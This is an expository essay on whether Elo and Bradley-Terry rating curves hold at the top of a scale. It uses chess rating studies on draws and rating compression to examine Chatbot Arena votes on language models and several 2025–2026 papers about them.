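Perhaps the most realistic story for chatbot answers is a checklist. The voter compares two answers point by point and stops at the first requirement that only one of them meets. Hamilton and colleagues describe the same process as a sudden-death shoot-out, and University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes, derives it from a batter facing a pitcher. If A meets each requirement with probability p and B with probability q, A's odds of winning are

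[p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

which is Bradley-Terry once more. Take a weak pair that meet 67% and 50% of requirements, and a strong pair that meet 99% and 98%. In both pairs the better model has odds of about 2:1, and the formula gives it a lead of about 120 points.

But the voter needs an average of 2 checks to tell the weak pair apart and 34 to tell the strong pair apart. A voter who guesses at random if five checks reveal no difference will choose the better model 66% of the time in the weak pair and 52% in the strong pair. The curve is the same at every level only if the voter keeps checking until a difference appears, however long that takes.

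Ties can have a similar effect. Since a tie counts as half a win for each side, more frequent ties between strong models would move their win rates toward 50%. This can happen even if the odds of a win against a loss stay the same, as they do in the chess model in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025).

### A change of unit that votes can't show

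If the curve did flatten near the top, it would be natural to expect the votes to contradict the ratings. Often they wouldn't.

Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, point out that the unit of a rating is as arbitrary as its zero. The international chess federation uses a scale of 400 and the football federation FIFA uses 600, but both scales can give the same predictions. The unit does no harm if it is fixed, but it becomes a problem if a point represents more skill in one part of the table than in another.

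Bertrand and colleagues propose a rating system that gives each player a strength and a consistency. The log-odds of A beating B equal the difference in their strengths multiplied by both players' consistencies. Suppose four models have equally spaced strengths, and consistency falls from each model to the next.

| Model | Strength | Consistency | Bradley-Terry rating | Win rate against the previous model |
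|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 87 | 62% |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 116 | 54% |
| 4 | 3 | 1/4 | 130 | 52% |

Bradley-Terry correctly predicts the win rate for every pair in this world, including the fourth model's 68% against the first. Yet equal steps in strength produce rating gaps of 87, 29 and 14 points. If the pattern continued, strength could grow forever without the rating passing 174.

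Someone looking at the votes would probably conclude that progress was slowing. That might be right, since shrinking steps in strength with constant consistency would produce exactly the same votes. Collecting more votes would not distinguish the two cases.

The example works so neatly because its numbers were chosen to be consistent, but something similar holds much more generally for close pairs. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance, so if the slope falls gradually with skill, the fit can put strong models closer together and still predict every close match-up well. It may be wrong about models far apart in skill, because the reduced gaps between them needn't add up to the actual log-odds.

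Failures of additivity are also easiest to detect when the gaps between models are wide. In the earlier example, with two steps of 64% and an outer pair at 70%, about 560 votes on each of the three pairs would shrink the margin of error to the size of the discrepancy. If neighboring models are 5 rating points apart and the outer gap falls short of the expected 10 by the same proportion, the discrepancy is only 2.6 points, and the same test takes about 200,000 votes on each pair.

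If the rating unit changes along the scale in a way that preserves additivity, only a comparison with an outside measure can reveal it. Chess has such a measure because strong programs can grade individual moves. University at Buffalo's notes compare ratings with the quality of players' moves to check whether the relationship is linear all the way up the scale. For language models, success on questions of known difficulty is an obvious candidate. But an outside measure has its own unit, so a curved relationship could mean that either scale is uneven.

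### Linking old and new models

Chains of shared opponents link Arena's earliest and latest models. The rating gap between them is therefore a sum of many smaller gaps, and systematic errors in those smaller gaps add up.

In a chain of ten models where each beats the one before it 52% of the time, each step is worth 14 points and the whole chain 125, so the last model should beat the first 67% of the time. But if voters tend to miss small improvements and notice large ones, the last model might win 80% of direct comparisons with the first, which corresponds to a lead of 241 points. Adding up the steps would then understate the lead by almost half. The mixture of easy and hard prompts described earlier causes the opposite error, where the steps add up to more than the direct lead.

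This matters most to people who use ratings to measure the speed of progress. If each new generation leads the last by fewer points, the chain alone can't show whether improvements are getting smaller or a given improvement is now worth fewer points.

A leaderboard can at least check the addition by putting old models back into battles with new ones. Where the ratings predict an 80% win rate, about 250 direct votes are enough to distinguish it from 75%, far fewer than the tens of thousands needed to separate models with close ratings. But the leaderboard would have to schedule these matches, which rating systems often lack. Bertrand and colleagues note that on the chess site Lichess, low-ranked players rarely meet high-ranked ones, and Arena gives extra battles to new and leading models. Even if the old models' results matched the predictions perfectly, the unit could still have changed,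 as the four-model example shows.

### Logistic, normal or a straight line

The choice of curve matters less than one might expect. The table compares the logistic curve, a normal curve scaled to match it at a 200-point rating gap, and a straight line that passes through 75% at 200 points and flattens at 400.

| Rating gap | Logistic | Normal | Clipped line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 51.4% | 51.3% |
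| 50 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 56.3% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 63.8% | 62.5% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 92.1% | 100% |
| 600 | 96.9% | 98.3% | 100% |

Hamilton and colleagues say that logistic and normal fits are usually very similar in practice, and they describe a game that connects the two. Two teams score at random, each at its own steady rate, and the first to reach a set number of goals wins. When the target is one goal, the win probability follows the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. As the target rises, the curve approaches the normal one.

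Distinguishing the logistic and normal curves in the table at a gap of 10 points would take more than nine million direct votes on a single pair, more than Arena has collected for all its text models combined. At a gap of 600 points, a few hundred votes would be enough. Near the frontier, all three curves are practically the same straight line, so replacing one with another wouldn't correct a slope that changes with skill level.

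The clipped line comes from Jeff Sonas, a chess statistician, who argued in 2002 that it fits games between strong players as well as the logistic curve does. Bodwin and Zhang add a theoretical argument based on incentives. Suppose a player is rated 1500 but has a true strength of 1600, and the system updates ratings after each game with K = 32. Under Elo's logistic curve, the player gains an average of 4.6 points from a game against someone rated 1550 but only 2.4 against someone rated 1850, which gives the player a reason to choose opponents carefully. With the straight line, the average gain is 4 points in both cases, because the opponent's rating cancels out of the calculation. Bodwin and Zhang call this opponent indifference.

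Full opponent indifference is too strong a requirement. It forces the margins by which win probabilities exceed 50% to add up along a chain of players, so the probabilities soon reach 100%. If each player beats the next 75% of the time, the first always beats the third, and a fourth can't be added to the chain. Bodwin and Zhang therefore require indifference only among reasonably close opponents. They prove that a strong version of this requirement leads exactly to Sonas's system.

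This is a good reason to use a straight line on a site where people choose whom to play. It is a weak reason on Arena, which picks the opponents and fits all the votes jointly, so a developer can't raise a model's rating by choosing favorable matches.

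## What chess shows about ratings at the top

Chess federations have applied one win-probability curve to players of every level for more than sixty years. FIDE, the international chess federation, rates everyone from schoolchildren to world champions and has records of millions of games, so anyone with access can check the curve's predictions.

Because a draw in chess counts as half a point, the curve predicts a player's average score rather than the chance of winning.

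### Favorites who score too little

Jeff Sonas, the statistician who proposed the straight-line curve, first compared predicted and actual scores in 2002, using 266,000 games from 1994 to 2001. He reported on the chess site ChessBase that players with a 100-point lead scored just over 61% rather than the predicted 64%. He has repeated the comparison several times since. The last column converts the actual score back into rating points.

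| Games played | Rating lead | Predicted score | Actual score | Lead that fits the actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2001 | 100 | 64% | 61% | about 80 |
| 2007–2010 | 240 | 80% | 76% | 200 |
| 2019–2023 | 200 | 76% | 68% | 131 |

In 2002 Sonas blamed the curve, but he changed his mind after getting 1.54 million games from FIDE, nearly every game it had rated between October 2007 and August 2010. In *The Elo rating system* (2011), he reported that real differences in strength were about five-sixths of the rated differences, whether the gap was large or small. Once he shrank every gap by that factor, the logistic curve fitted well. The curve had the right shape, but the ratings were too spread out. He withdrew his earlier straight-line model, which he attributed to having studied only strong players.

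This is less reassuring about top players than it sounds. When Sonas kept only games between players rated 2200 or higher, he still got a straight line. He set that result aside because strong players were once weak, so any realistic pool must include both. That is a good reason for a federation that must rate everybody, but it doesn't settle whether the strongest players follow the same curve as the rest.

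In *What's Wrong With the Elo System?*, Sonas (2020) studied games from 2017 to 2019 and found that favorites' shortfall was largest among players rated 1400 to 1800 and smaller among the best players. Players rated in the 1900s scored 86.6% against players rated in the 1400s, where FIDE predicted 92%. He also warned that a new prediction curve wouldn't solve the problem. If FIDE predicted lower scores for favorites, they would gain more rating points from the same results, and ratings would spread out further until favorites fell short again.

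In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2024) attributes the problem mainly to the formula for a player's first rating. Many new players started with ratings below their real strength and took points from established opponents. Those opponents then became underrated and took points from others. Ratings fell most at the bottom, which stretched the scale. Against opponents rated 1400, players rated 1000 performed like players rated 1144, and players rated 2000 performed like players rated 1731, so a 1,000-point difference in ratings reflected a real difference of less than 600.

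Some shortfall would remain even if FIDE fixed this, because ratings are estimates. Suppose two players are rated 200 points apart, and each rating has a standard error of 100 points. The favorite's expected score is then about 74%, not 76%. The true gap may be larger or smaller than 200, but the expected-score curve flattens as gaps grow, so a gap 100 points larger would raise the favorite's score less than a gap 100 points smaller would lower it.

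In March 2024, FIDE raised every rating between 1000 and 2000, as FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced. The formula was

new rating = 0.6 × old rating + 800

so a player rated 1000 went up to 1400, a player rated 1500 went up to 1700, and a player rated 2000 stayed put. FIDE also changed the calculation of first ratings. Sonas expected the one-time increase to close only about two-thirds of the gap between predicted and actual scores. Ratings above 2000 were also too spread out, though less so, as Sonas (2023), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, acknowledged, but he thought it unwise to adjust the ratings of masters.

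Arena's joint fit avoids this particular problem, because a newcomer can't start with an inaccurate rating and take points from its opponents. The fit also makes each model's predicted number of wins match its actual number, so favorites can win less often than predicted in one part of the table only if they win more often than predicted elsewhere.

### Grading the moves

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, uses a chess engine (a chess-playing program) to check whether a 100-point rating difference represents as much skill at 1200 as at 2200. His measures include the match rate, which is how often a player chooses the engine's top-ranked move. He also measures the average error, which is how much worse the player's moves are than the engine's, adjusted for how lopsided the position already is.

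In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?*, Regan (2023) recalls that in 2011 he and Guy Haworth found that both measures changed linearly with rating from 1600 to 2700. When he later had enough games to go down to 1000, the line for the match rate bent. He then tried a more lenient measure, which counts any of the engine's top three moves that is at most half a pawn worse than its best move. On this measure, the graph looked like two straight lines meeting near 2000.

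Regan would have had to raise the lowest ratings by 335 to 400 points to straighten these graphs. Sonas had arrived at 400 from game results alone. Their agreement is good evidence that the scale was uneven, and that the bend was near 2000, not at the top. The match rate rose steadily with rating from 2000 to about 2700. Regan has less data above 2700.

The average error complicates this. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+*, notes from Regan's seminar, shows that at the Chess Olympiads of 2010 to 2018, average error changed linearly with rating even below 1400, where the match rate curved. In the second half of 2024, after FIDE's correction, the match rate was linear and the average error curved. By January 2025 both were nearly linear, and Regan considered the correction a success, though he doubted that 1400 could last as the minimum rating.

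So someone who trusted only the average error would have seen little wrong with the old scale, and might have thought FIDE had overcorrected it. Regan believes that both measures should be linear in rating, but they need not be. His case is persuasive mainly because it agrees with the game results.

### Letting draws depend on skill

Strong players draw more often than weak ones, which matters for the rating scale even if the curve predicts average scores correctly. The Bradley-Terry formula has no place for draws. In 1970 Roger Davidson extended it by giving each outcome a weight and dividing by the sum of the three:

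- A wins: e^a
- B wins: e^b
- tie: ν × e^((a + b)/2)

Here a and b are the players' strengths, and ν (the Greek letter nu) sets how common ties are. The odds of a win against a loss are still e^(a − b), as in Bradley-Terry. Dividing all three weights by e^((a + b)/2) leaves

- A wins: e^((a − b)/2)
- B wins: e^(−(a − b)/2)
- tie: ν

In Davidson's model, the probabilities of a win, tie or loss depend on the players only through the gap a − b, so the model keeps scale invariance. Two equal players tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), whether they are beginners or grandmasters.

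Among real players, draws become more common as ratings rise. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) counted draws in 7.7 million FIDE games, after adjusting the ratings for the stretching that Sonas had found. The share of draws was 22% when the two players' average rating was about 1800 and 40% when it was about 2400. Closer match-ups among strong players may explain part of this increase, but Glickman found that they don't explain all of it. He took 19,453 games from international tournaments between 1995 and 2007, all with rating gaps of at most 200 points, and estimated the effect of the average rating separately from that of the gap. Draws still became more likely as the average rose, particularly among the higher-rated players.

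His model changes Davidson's weight for a tie to

e^(β₀ + (1 + β₁)(a + b)/2)

After the same division as before, the weight is

e^(β₀ + β₁m)

where m is the average strength of the two players. If β₁ is zero, this is Davidson's model with ν = e^β₀. If β₁ is positive, stronger pairs tie more often. The model also lets the advantage of playing White grow with skill.

Glickman fitted it to 24,888 games from the US Opens of 2006 to 2019. These tournaments are suitable because they pair players of very different strengths in the early rounds and players of similar strength later. He used each player's rating before the tournament as a starting estimate of strength, on a scale where zero corresponds to a rating of 1500.

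The estimates were −0.471 for β₀ and 0.120 for β₁, with a 95% interval of 0.103 to 0.138 for β₁. Leaving aside White's advantage, the formula predicts that two players rated 1500 will draw 24% of their games. For two players rated about 1850 (a strength of 2), it predicts 28%. Glickman's paper gives 49% for this case, but that doesn't follow from the formula. Extending the formula to two players rated 2500 gives 38%. A version with the same tie rate and White advantage at every level fitted the games much worse.

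The odds of a win against a loss don't contain β₀ or β₁. They depend only on the gap in strength and on White's advantage, which hardly changes with rating. Excluding draws, White's odds against an equal opponent rise from 1.20 at a rating of 1500 to 1.24 at about 1850. So in this model, a given gap produces almost the same odds of a win against a loss at every level. Glickman built this into the formula, so the good fit isn't direct evidence for it.

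### How ties squeeze the scale

Ordinary Elo ratings depend on all games, ties included, and the size of the resulting squeeze is easy to work out.

Let d be the share of games that are tied, and p the stronger player's share of the decisive games. The stronger player's expected score is

score = p(1 − d) + d/2

which can be rearranged as

score − 1/2 = (1 − d)(p − 1/2)

Ties therefore reduce the player's advantage over 50% in proportion to how often they occur. For example, a player who wins decisive games at odds of 2:1 has a p of two-thirds.

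| Share of ties | Expected score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 120 |
| 20% | 63% | 95 |
| 40% | 60% | 70 |
| 70% | 55% | 35 |
| 95% | 51% | 6 |

The player wins the same share of decisive games in every row, but the rating gap falls from 120 points to 6. For gaps of this size, the rating gap is approximately the gap without ties multiplied by the share of decisive games.

Sonas's comparisons wouldn't reveal this change of unit. If two players draw 70% of their games and the better one wins two-thirds of the rest, the Elo system will rate them about 35 points apart and correctly predict a 55% score for the better player. Only a separate count of draws, or an outside measure such as Regan's, would reveal the change.

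Ties also make it harder to tell who is better. When 95% of games are tied, it takes about 20 times as many games, which gives the same number of decisive ones. The gap shrinks to a twentieth of its original size, so the earlier rule that halving the gap quadruples the votes would imply 400 times as many games. The increase is smaller because scores vary much less when most games are tied.

### Where almost everything is a draw

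In correspondence chess, players can have weeks to make a move and are usually allowed to consult engines. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) reports that about 95% of games between the top players are drawn. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) asked Glickman for a new rating system in 2021 because its Elo ratings were stagnating at the top.

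Glickman tuned his model on ICCF games from 2016 to 2022. The version that predicted results best had a draw rate of 42% between two players rated 1500 and 95% between two players rated 2500. Under those settings, if an ordinary Elo system rated the same results, a 100-point difference in the model's strengths would produce the following Elo gaps.

| Strengths of the two players | Stronger player's expected score | Elo gap |
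|---|---|---|
| 1450 and 1550 | 58.3% | 58 |
| 2300 and 2400 | 51.2% | 8 |
| 2400 and 2500 | 50.9% | 6 |

Ordinary Elo would shrink gaps near the top of this scale to about a tenth of the size it gives the same gaps around 1500. The results near the top would also look almost perfectly additive. The two steps from 2300 to 2500 add up to 13.9 Elo points and the direct match-up gives 14.2, a difference too small to detect with any realistic number of games.

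Correcting for the squeeze produced ratings that ICCF officials thought their members wouldn't accept. In the version that predicted best, many players with ICCF ratings of 2400 or more would have gone above 3000, partly because its settings also let strengths drift by about 80 points every three months. The system in use since 2023 assumes draw rates of 60% at 1500 and 80% at 2500, along with much slower drift, and keeps the top players below 3000. The rating gap between two elite players therefore depends partly on what officials thought members would accept.

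The model would also have given points to both players when equally rated opponents drew, because strong players draw more often and a draw is therefore evidence that both are strong. Glickman changed the update rule to prevent this.

Engine testers have the same problem with draws, since two top engines will draw nearly every game from the normal starting position. Instead, they usually start games from unbalanced openings, in which one side already has a clear advantage, and have each engine play both sides. Equally good engines should get the same results from the favored side, but a slightly better engine will more often win from that side and hold a draw from the other.

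Unbalanced openings can widen the measured gap between two engines. Suppose a side wins only if its advantage passes some threshold, luck adds logistic noise to that advantage, and equal engines draw 95% of games from a balanced start. If testers instead use openings in which the favored side wins half the time and nearly always draws otherwise, a small difference in skill has about five times as much effect on the average score. Two engines 10 Elo points apart with balanced openings would be about 50 points apart if the same two engines played unbalanced ones. Elo gaps between engines are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which openings the testers used.

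### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Ties affect Arena ratings in the same way, and so do random votes, since a random choice is worth half a win on average. Prompts hard enough that strong models still sometimes fail are roughly equivalent to unbalanced openings. A leaderboard that used more of these prompts would probably show larger gaps at the top, but its ratings would measure something narrower.

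The ties may have a different cause, however. Strong chess players draw because they make few mistakes, and a game without serious mistakes is almost certainly a draw. Chess skill has a ceiling for the same reason. Regan extended the line for the engine's top three moves until it reached 100%, which gave a rating of about 4000, and he found this consistent with the ratings of the best programs. Simple factual questions have a similar ceiling. But nobody knows what a perfect business plan or short story would look like, or whether one could exist, so two excellent answers to an open-ended request may still differ a lot in quality.

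The rules of chess determine whether a game is a draw, so two engines that draw from a balanced opening have achieved equal results. A tie between two chatbots is a voter's opinion, and the voter may have missed an error in one of the answers.

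## Whether votes on language models follow the curve

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) applies the kind of check Sonas made on chess games to 1,493,621 Arena battles among 129 language models, and to records from seven games, including chess, Go and tennis. The Bradley-Terry model failed the check on all eight datasets. For Arena the p-value was 0.001, meaning that if votes followed the model, a mismatch at least this large would occur about once in a thousand samples.

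With this many votes, even a trivial departure from the curve can be statistically significant. The test shows little about the kind of departure, and other results in the same paper suggest it was small.

### What the test could detect

Tang and colleagues split the votes at random into two halves. From one half they calculated two extra numbers, g₁ and g₂, for every battle. On the other half they fitted Bradley-Terry twice, once as usual and once with the extra numbers:

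log-odds of A over B = a − b + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂

If the formula is right, a and b contain all the useful information, and the best values of α₁ and α₂ are zero apart from noise. The test compares the improvement from the extra numbers with what chance alone would produce.

For most of the games, the extra numbers were the two players' own ratings, taken from the first half of the data. Adding them can reveal almost nothing about whether the level of play matters. Any weighted sum of two ratings is a multiple of their difference plus a multiple of their total. The difference can't help, because the program can already adjust a and b. The total could help only if being listed first gave an advantage that changed with skill, and the team had swapped the two players at random to remove any such advantage. The best weight for the total is therefore about zero, whatever the real win rates are.

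This version of the test did not reject the formula on Arena's votes, but it overwhelmingly rejected it for chess and Go, which is hard to explain. Perhaps the fitting program stopped before finding the best ratings for hundreds of thousands of players, and the ratings from the other half moved it closer to the best fit.

For Arena, the team substituted a different feature. They gave each model two values, u and v, chosen so that

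u(A) × v(B) − u(B) × v(A)

predicted the log-odds in the first half as well as possible, and they used the two products as g₁ and g₂. If v is the same for every model, this expression reduces to Bradley-Terry. If v shrinks as models get stronger, it becomes Bertrand and colleagues' model, in which consistency can fall with skill. If v is positive for some models and negative for others, it can describe cycles. It can also partly absorb a curve of the wrong shape. So the rejection shows that additivity fails somewhere in Arena's votes, but it doesn't single out level as the reason. Nor could this test detect a change of unit that preserves additivity.

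Trying a second feature after the first one failed makes a p-value less impressive, but doubling 0.001 changes little.

Another version of the test used each model's running Elo rating just before the vote, and it rejected the Bradley-Terry formula far more strongly (p below 10⁻¹⁰). A running rating reflects a model's recent results, which a fixed strength can't capture. If users' prompts changed over the months, or a company updated a model without renaming it, this test would reject Bradley-Terry even if the formula fitted each week's votes perfectly.

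### Richer models predict no better

Tang and colleagues also used several methods to predict each vote from the votes before it. The table gives each method's average penalty per vote. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time would score 0.6931. Hearthstone is an online card game, and its "players" here are 27 types of deck.

| Method | Arena | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, one number per competitor | 0.6607 | 0.6898 |
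| Several numbers per competitor | 0.6611 | 0.6847 |
| A separate win rate for every pair | 0.6619 | 0.6853 |

The richer methods allow for cycles and other departures from additivity. They beat Elo on Hearthstone, where some decks are presumably strong against particular opposing decks, but they don't beat it on Arena.

One reason Elo did better on Arena is that the other methods have more numbers to estimate. The 129 models form 8,256 pairs, with about 180 votes each if Arena had spread them evenly, so a separate rate for each pair would have a margin of about ±7 percentage points. Elo uses every vote on a model to predict all of its battles. This explains why Elo also did better than separate pair rates on tennis and StarCraft, where most players have few games. It can't be the whole explanation for Arena, which has more battles per competitor than any of the other datasets. The method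 that gives each model several numbers hardly improved on Bradley-Terry even when the team fitted it to all the Arena votes at once, which shows there was little extra pattern to find.

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs (2026)* reports a similar result for comparisons judged by language models. After a selection step called truncation, the Bradley-Terry model predicted new comparisons no worse than the pairs' own win rates did.

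This suggests that the curve is adequate for a rough prediction about an arbitrary pair of models. It is weaker evidence about the frontier, because small errors add little to the penalty when the odds are nearly even. If the true win rate is 57% and the prediction is 55%, the added penalty is 0.0008 per vote, less than the difference between the top and bottom rows for Arena. Yet those two percentage points correspond to 14 rating points, twice the leader's margin over second place in November 2026. An error confined to the best few models would also have little effect on an average over all 129.

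Good average predictions don't guarantee the right order either, if the schedule is uneven. Tang and colleagues construct an example with five players who satisfy strong transitivity. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but the schedule never pairs them. Player 3 meets only player 5, the weakest, and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 meets the champion and player 4, who barely beats player 5. With unlimited data, Elo puts player 3 about 640 points above player 2. Arena's schedule is much less extreme, though strong models met strong opponents more often than they would by chance (the correlation between opponents' ratings was 0.37). Arena's weights for frequent match-ups don't provide any data on pairs of models that never met.

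### Votes between related models

A newer study found a specific place where the formula fails. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024 and about 136,000 from 2025. They added a multiplier k to the formula:

log-odds of A over B = k × (a − b)

The value of k was fixed at 1 for pairs of models from different laboratories and estimated for pairs from the same laboratory. A k above 1 means votes are more lopsided than the ratings imply.

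| Pair | k, votes to August 2024 | k, votes from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one laboratory | 1.12 | 1.17 |

Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive battles, which equals a lead of 105 rating points. Their results against shared opponents implied a win rate of 60.3%, or a lead of 73 points.

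Thurstone's account of noise predicts this, because related models share some of their noise. If unrelated models share none, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between the noise in the two versions. The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted, since ties are more common between related models. Counting a tie as half a win, as Arena does, reduces the multiplier for versions to 1.19.

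The formula fit the votes on unrelated models well. Bakshi and colleagues compared the direct votes on each pair with the gap implied by votes against shared opponents, in effect testing additivity on thousands of triples at once. The slope was 0.99, and perfect additivity would give 1.

Six of November's top ten models came from Anthropic and three from Google, so 18 of the 45 possible pairs shared a maker. In the 2024 votes, only about 11% of battles were between models from the same maker. But multiplying a small rating gap by k barely changes the predicted win rate. Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points, and even a k of 1.37 would raise Carbon's predicted win rate only from 51.0% to 51.4%. Correcting the 2024 ratings for shared makers changed them by 2.2 points on average and by no more than 8 for any model.

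Flexible methods that had to find the special pairs from votes alone again gained almost nothing. A laboratory comparing its new model with its old one would do better to collect direct votes between the two. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 such votes are enough to measure the win rate to within 3 percentage points.

### Strong pairs against weak pairs

None of these tests compares the fit among strong models with the fit among weak ones, and no such comparison seems to have been published. Bakshi and colleagues come close by sorting pairs by the size of the gap. Among the fifth of unrelated pairs with the smallest gaps, the slope was 1.08, so close battles were, if anything, slightly more decisive than the formula implies. They contrast their findings with a 2026 paper by Xing, whose theory of limited attention predicts less decisive votes when two models are hard to tell apart.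 But a close pair can be two weak models or two strong ones, so the 1.08 slope doesn't show whether the curve flattens with skill.

The votes are also old, with the most recent from July 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first. By November 2026 it ranked 95th, so the tests cover few, if any, of the models now above it.

One could test this directly by estimating the best models' strengths only from their battles with weaker models, then checking whether the resulting gaps predict the votes when the best models meet each other. Suppose the frontier pairs are typically 20 points apart and the curve among them is a fifth flatter than it should be. About 29,000 direct votes, pooled over all the pairs, would be enough to detect this if the indirect ratings were exact. But indirect ratings always have some error, and even 10 points would be half the gap, so each model would also need tens of thousands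 of votes against weaker opponents. Arena could probably run this test for models that have been on the site for a while.

The small number of frontier models also makes it harder for an outsider to test whether votes follow the curve. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, prove that when every pair meets k times, the smallest departure from the curve that a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of competitors. Going from 427 models to the top 50, with the same number of votes per pair, makes the smallest detectable departure about three times as large.

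### Mixing easy and hard prompts

Mixing easy and hard prompts can break additivity, as in the earlier example, even if Bradley-Terry is exactly right for each kind of prompt, because an average of logistic curves is not a logistic curve. The size of the error depends on the mixture. Suppose that on hard prompts A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, so A beats C 94% of the time, and that voters choose at random on easy prompts.

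In the table, the models' win rates on hard prompts are fixed, and only the share of coin-flip prompts varies. The last column gives the number of votes needed on each of the three pairs for the margin of error to equal the discrepancy.

| Coin-flip prompts | A over B, and B over C | Rating gap per step | A over C, predicted | A over C, actual | Votes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 182 | 89% | 85% | 600 |
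| 50% | 65% | 108 | 78% | 72% | 600 |
| 80% | 56% | 42 | 62% | 59% | 3,000 |
| 90% | 53% | 21 | 56% | 54% | 11,500 |

The same advantage on hard prompts produces a rating gap of 182 points in one mixture of prompts and 21 in another. If the share of prompts that both models handle equally well rises as models improve, a point near the top of the table represents a larger advantage on hard prompts than a point near the bottom. This would also become harder to detect from the votes, because the misfit with the curve becomes less visible as rating gaps shrink.

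Real models differ by type of prompt in more complicated ways. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, followed Arena's ratings in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, from March 2024 to September 2026. They took each developer's best model and removed its overall strength and the average level of each category, which left the developer's relative strength or weakness in that category. In 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was always relatively strong in creative writing.

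They explain this with a game in which developers divide their investment among capabilities to maximize their average win rate, minus costs. A developer that can produce one capability more cheaply than its rivals has a reason to concentrate on it. In an example with two developers and two capabilities, each developer is four times as productive in its own specialty and invests only in that. Diminishing returns also let developers that are behind catch up. In the data, a developer that was 10 points further behind in a category tended to improve 4.8 points more with its next release.

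Models can have nearly equal overall ratings and still be good at different things. Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model, averaged over categories, shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. They interpret this as convergence in performance, which may well be right, but the gaps would also shrink if a growing share of prompts gave either model an equal chance of winning. That would also shrink models' relative strengths across categories, which did get smaller later in the period after growing at first. Ratings alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

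### Votes in different languages

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that the most important mixture is that of languages. They used Arena's 2025 release, which has 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models in 116 languages. They conclude that one overall ranking hides groups of voters who agree among themselves but conflict with other groups. Several of their numbers support this conclusion less well than they seem to.

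They report that most decisive votes cancel out, where a vote for A over B is cancelled by one for B over A. The share is nearly two-thirds in the abstract and 72.28% in the introduction. Either share is to be expected from models of similar quality. If a uniform population of voters chose between two models 100 points apart, the higher-rated model would win about 64% of the time. The other model's 36 votes in every 100 would cancel 36 of the winner's, so about 72% would cancel.

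They also say that a 50-point gap gives the better model a 53% chance of winning, but the correct figure is 57%. Their conversion uses powers of e where the Elo scale uses powers of 10, so their table gives a 73% chance of winning for a 400-point lead instead of 91%. According to the abstract, win probabilities within the top 50 are at most 53%, but in their own ranking the first model has 1144 points and the 50th has 876, which implies an 82% win rate.

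Moondra and colleagues report that ratings spread out by two orders of magnitude more when each language, or each combination of language and task, gets its own ranking. They interpret the wide spread as agreement within the group. But they ranked groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models. With so few votes, a model that wins both of its two battles gets an enormous rating because nothing in the data limits it. They also tested each ranking on the same votes they had fitted it to, which overstates accuracy most for small groups. Rankings of random groups had much smaller spreads, but this is a fair control only if the random groups were equally small.

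In their paper's example of creative writing in Italian, one vote went to a Llama 4 model over GPT-4.1 mini, and another went to OpenAI's o3 over an Amazon model. No vote connected the two pairs, yet the fit still ranked all four models.

Language could still matter a lot, since models surely differ in how well they write Thai or Arabic. The natural test is to fit a ranking for each language to some of its votes and use it to predict the rest.

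### Publishing more than one ranking

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a small set of rankings. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a set probability, such as 65%, and they use a program to search for the fewest rankings that together cover nearly all votes. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking.

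This is less impressive than it sounds, because a vote counts as covered if any of the rankings predicts it correctly. A very confident ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote, and five very confident random rankings would cover about 97%. The program chose rankings for Dutch creativity prompts and Arabic coding prompts, among others, and these were probably among the small groups with extreme ratings. A portfolio is useful only if people know in advance which ranking applies to them.

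Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid this difficulty by tying the ranking to the prompt. Each model's strength becomes a straight line:

strength = base + slope × x

where x is some feature of the prompt, such as its length. Two models change places at the length where their lines cross. In an example with five older models, from a dataset of about 55,000 votes, the order did change with length. For long prompts the uncertainty was so great that the data didn't support any order among several of the models. Their method then leaves those models unranked relative to each other.

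If Bradley-Terry holds for each type of prompt, this approach removes the error from mixing them, but Bradley-Terry may not hold even then. When Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate rating for each of 20 topics, votes between related models were more decisive than the ratings predicted. Separate rankings for each type of prompt also need more votes. November's top model had a margin of error of ±10 points, and dividing its votes equally among eight categories would widen that to about ±28 in each, which is more than the gap between first and tenth place.

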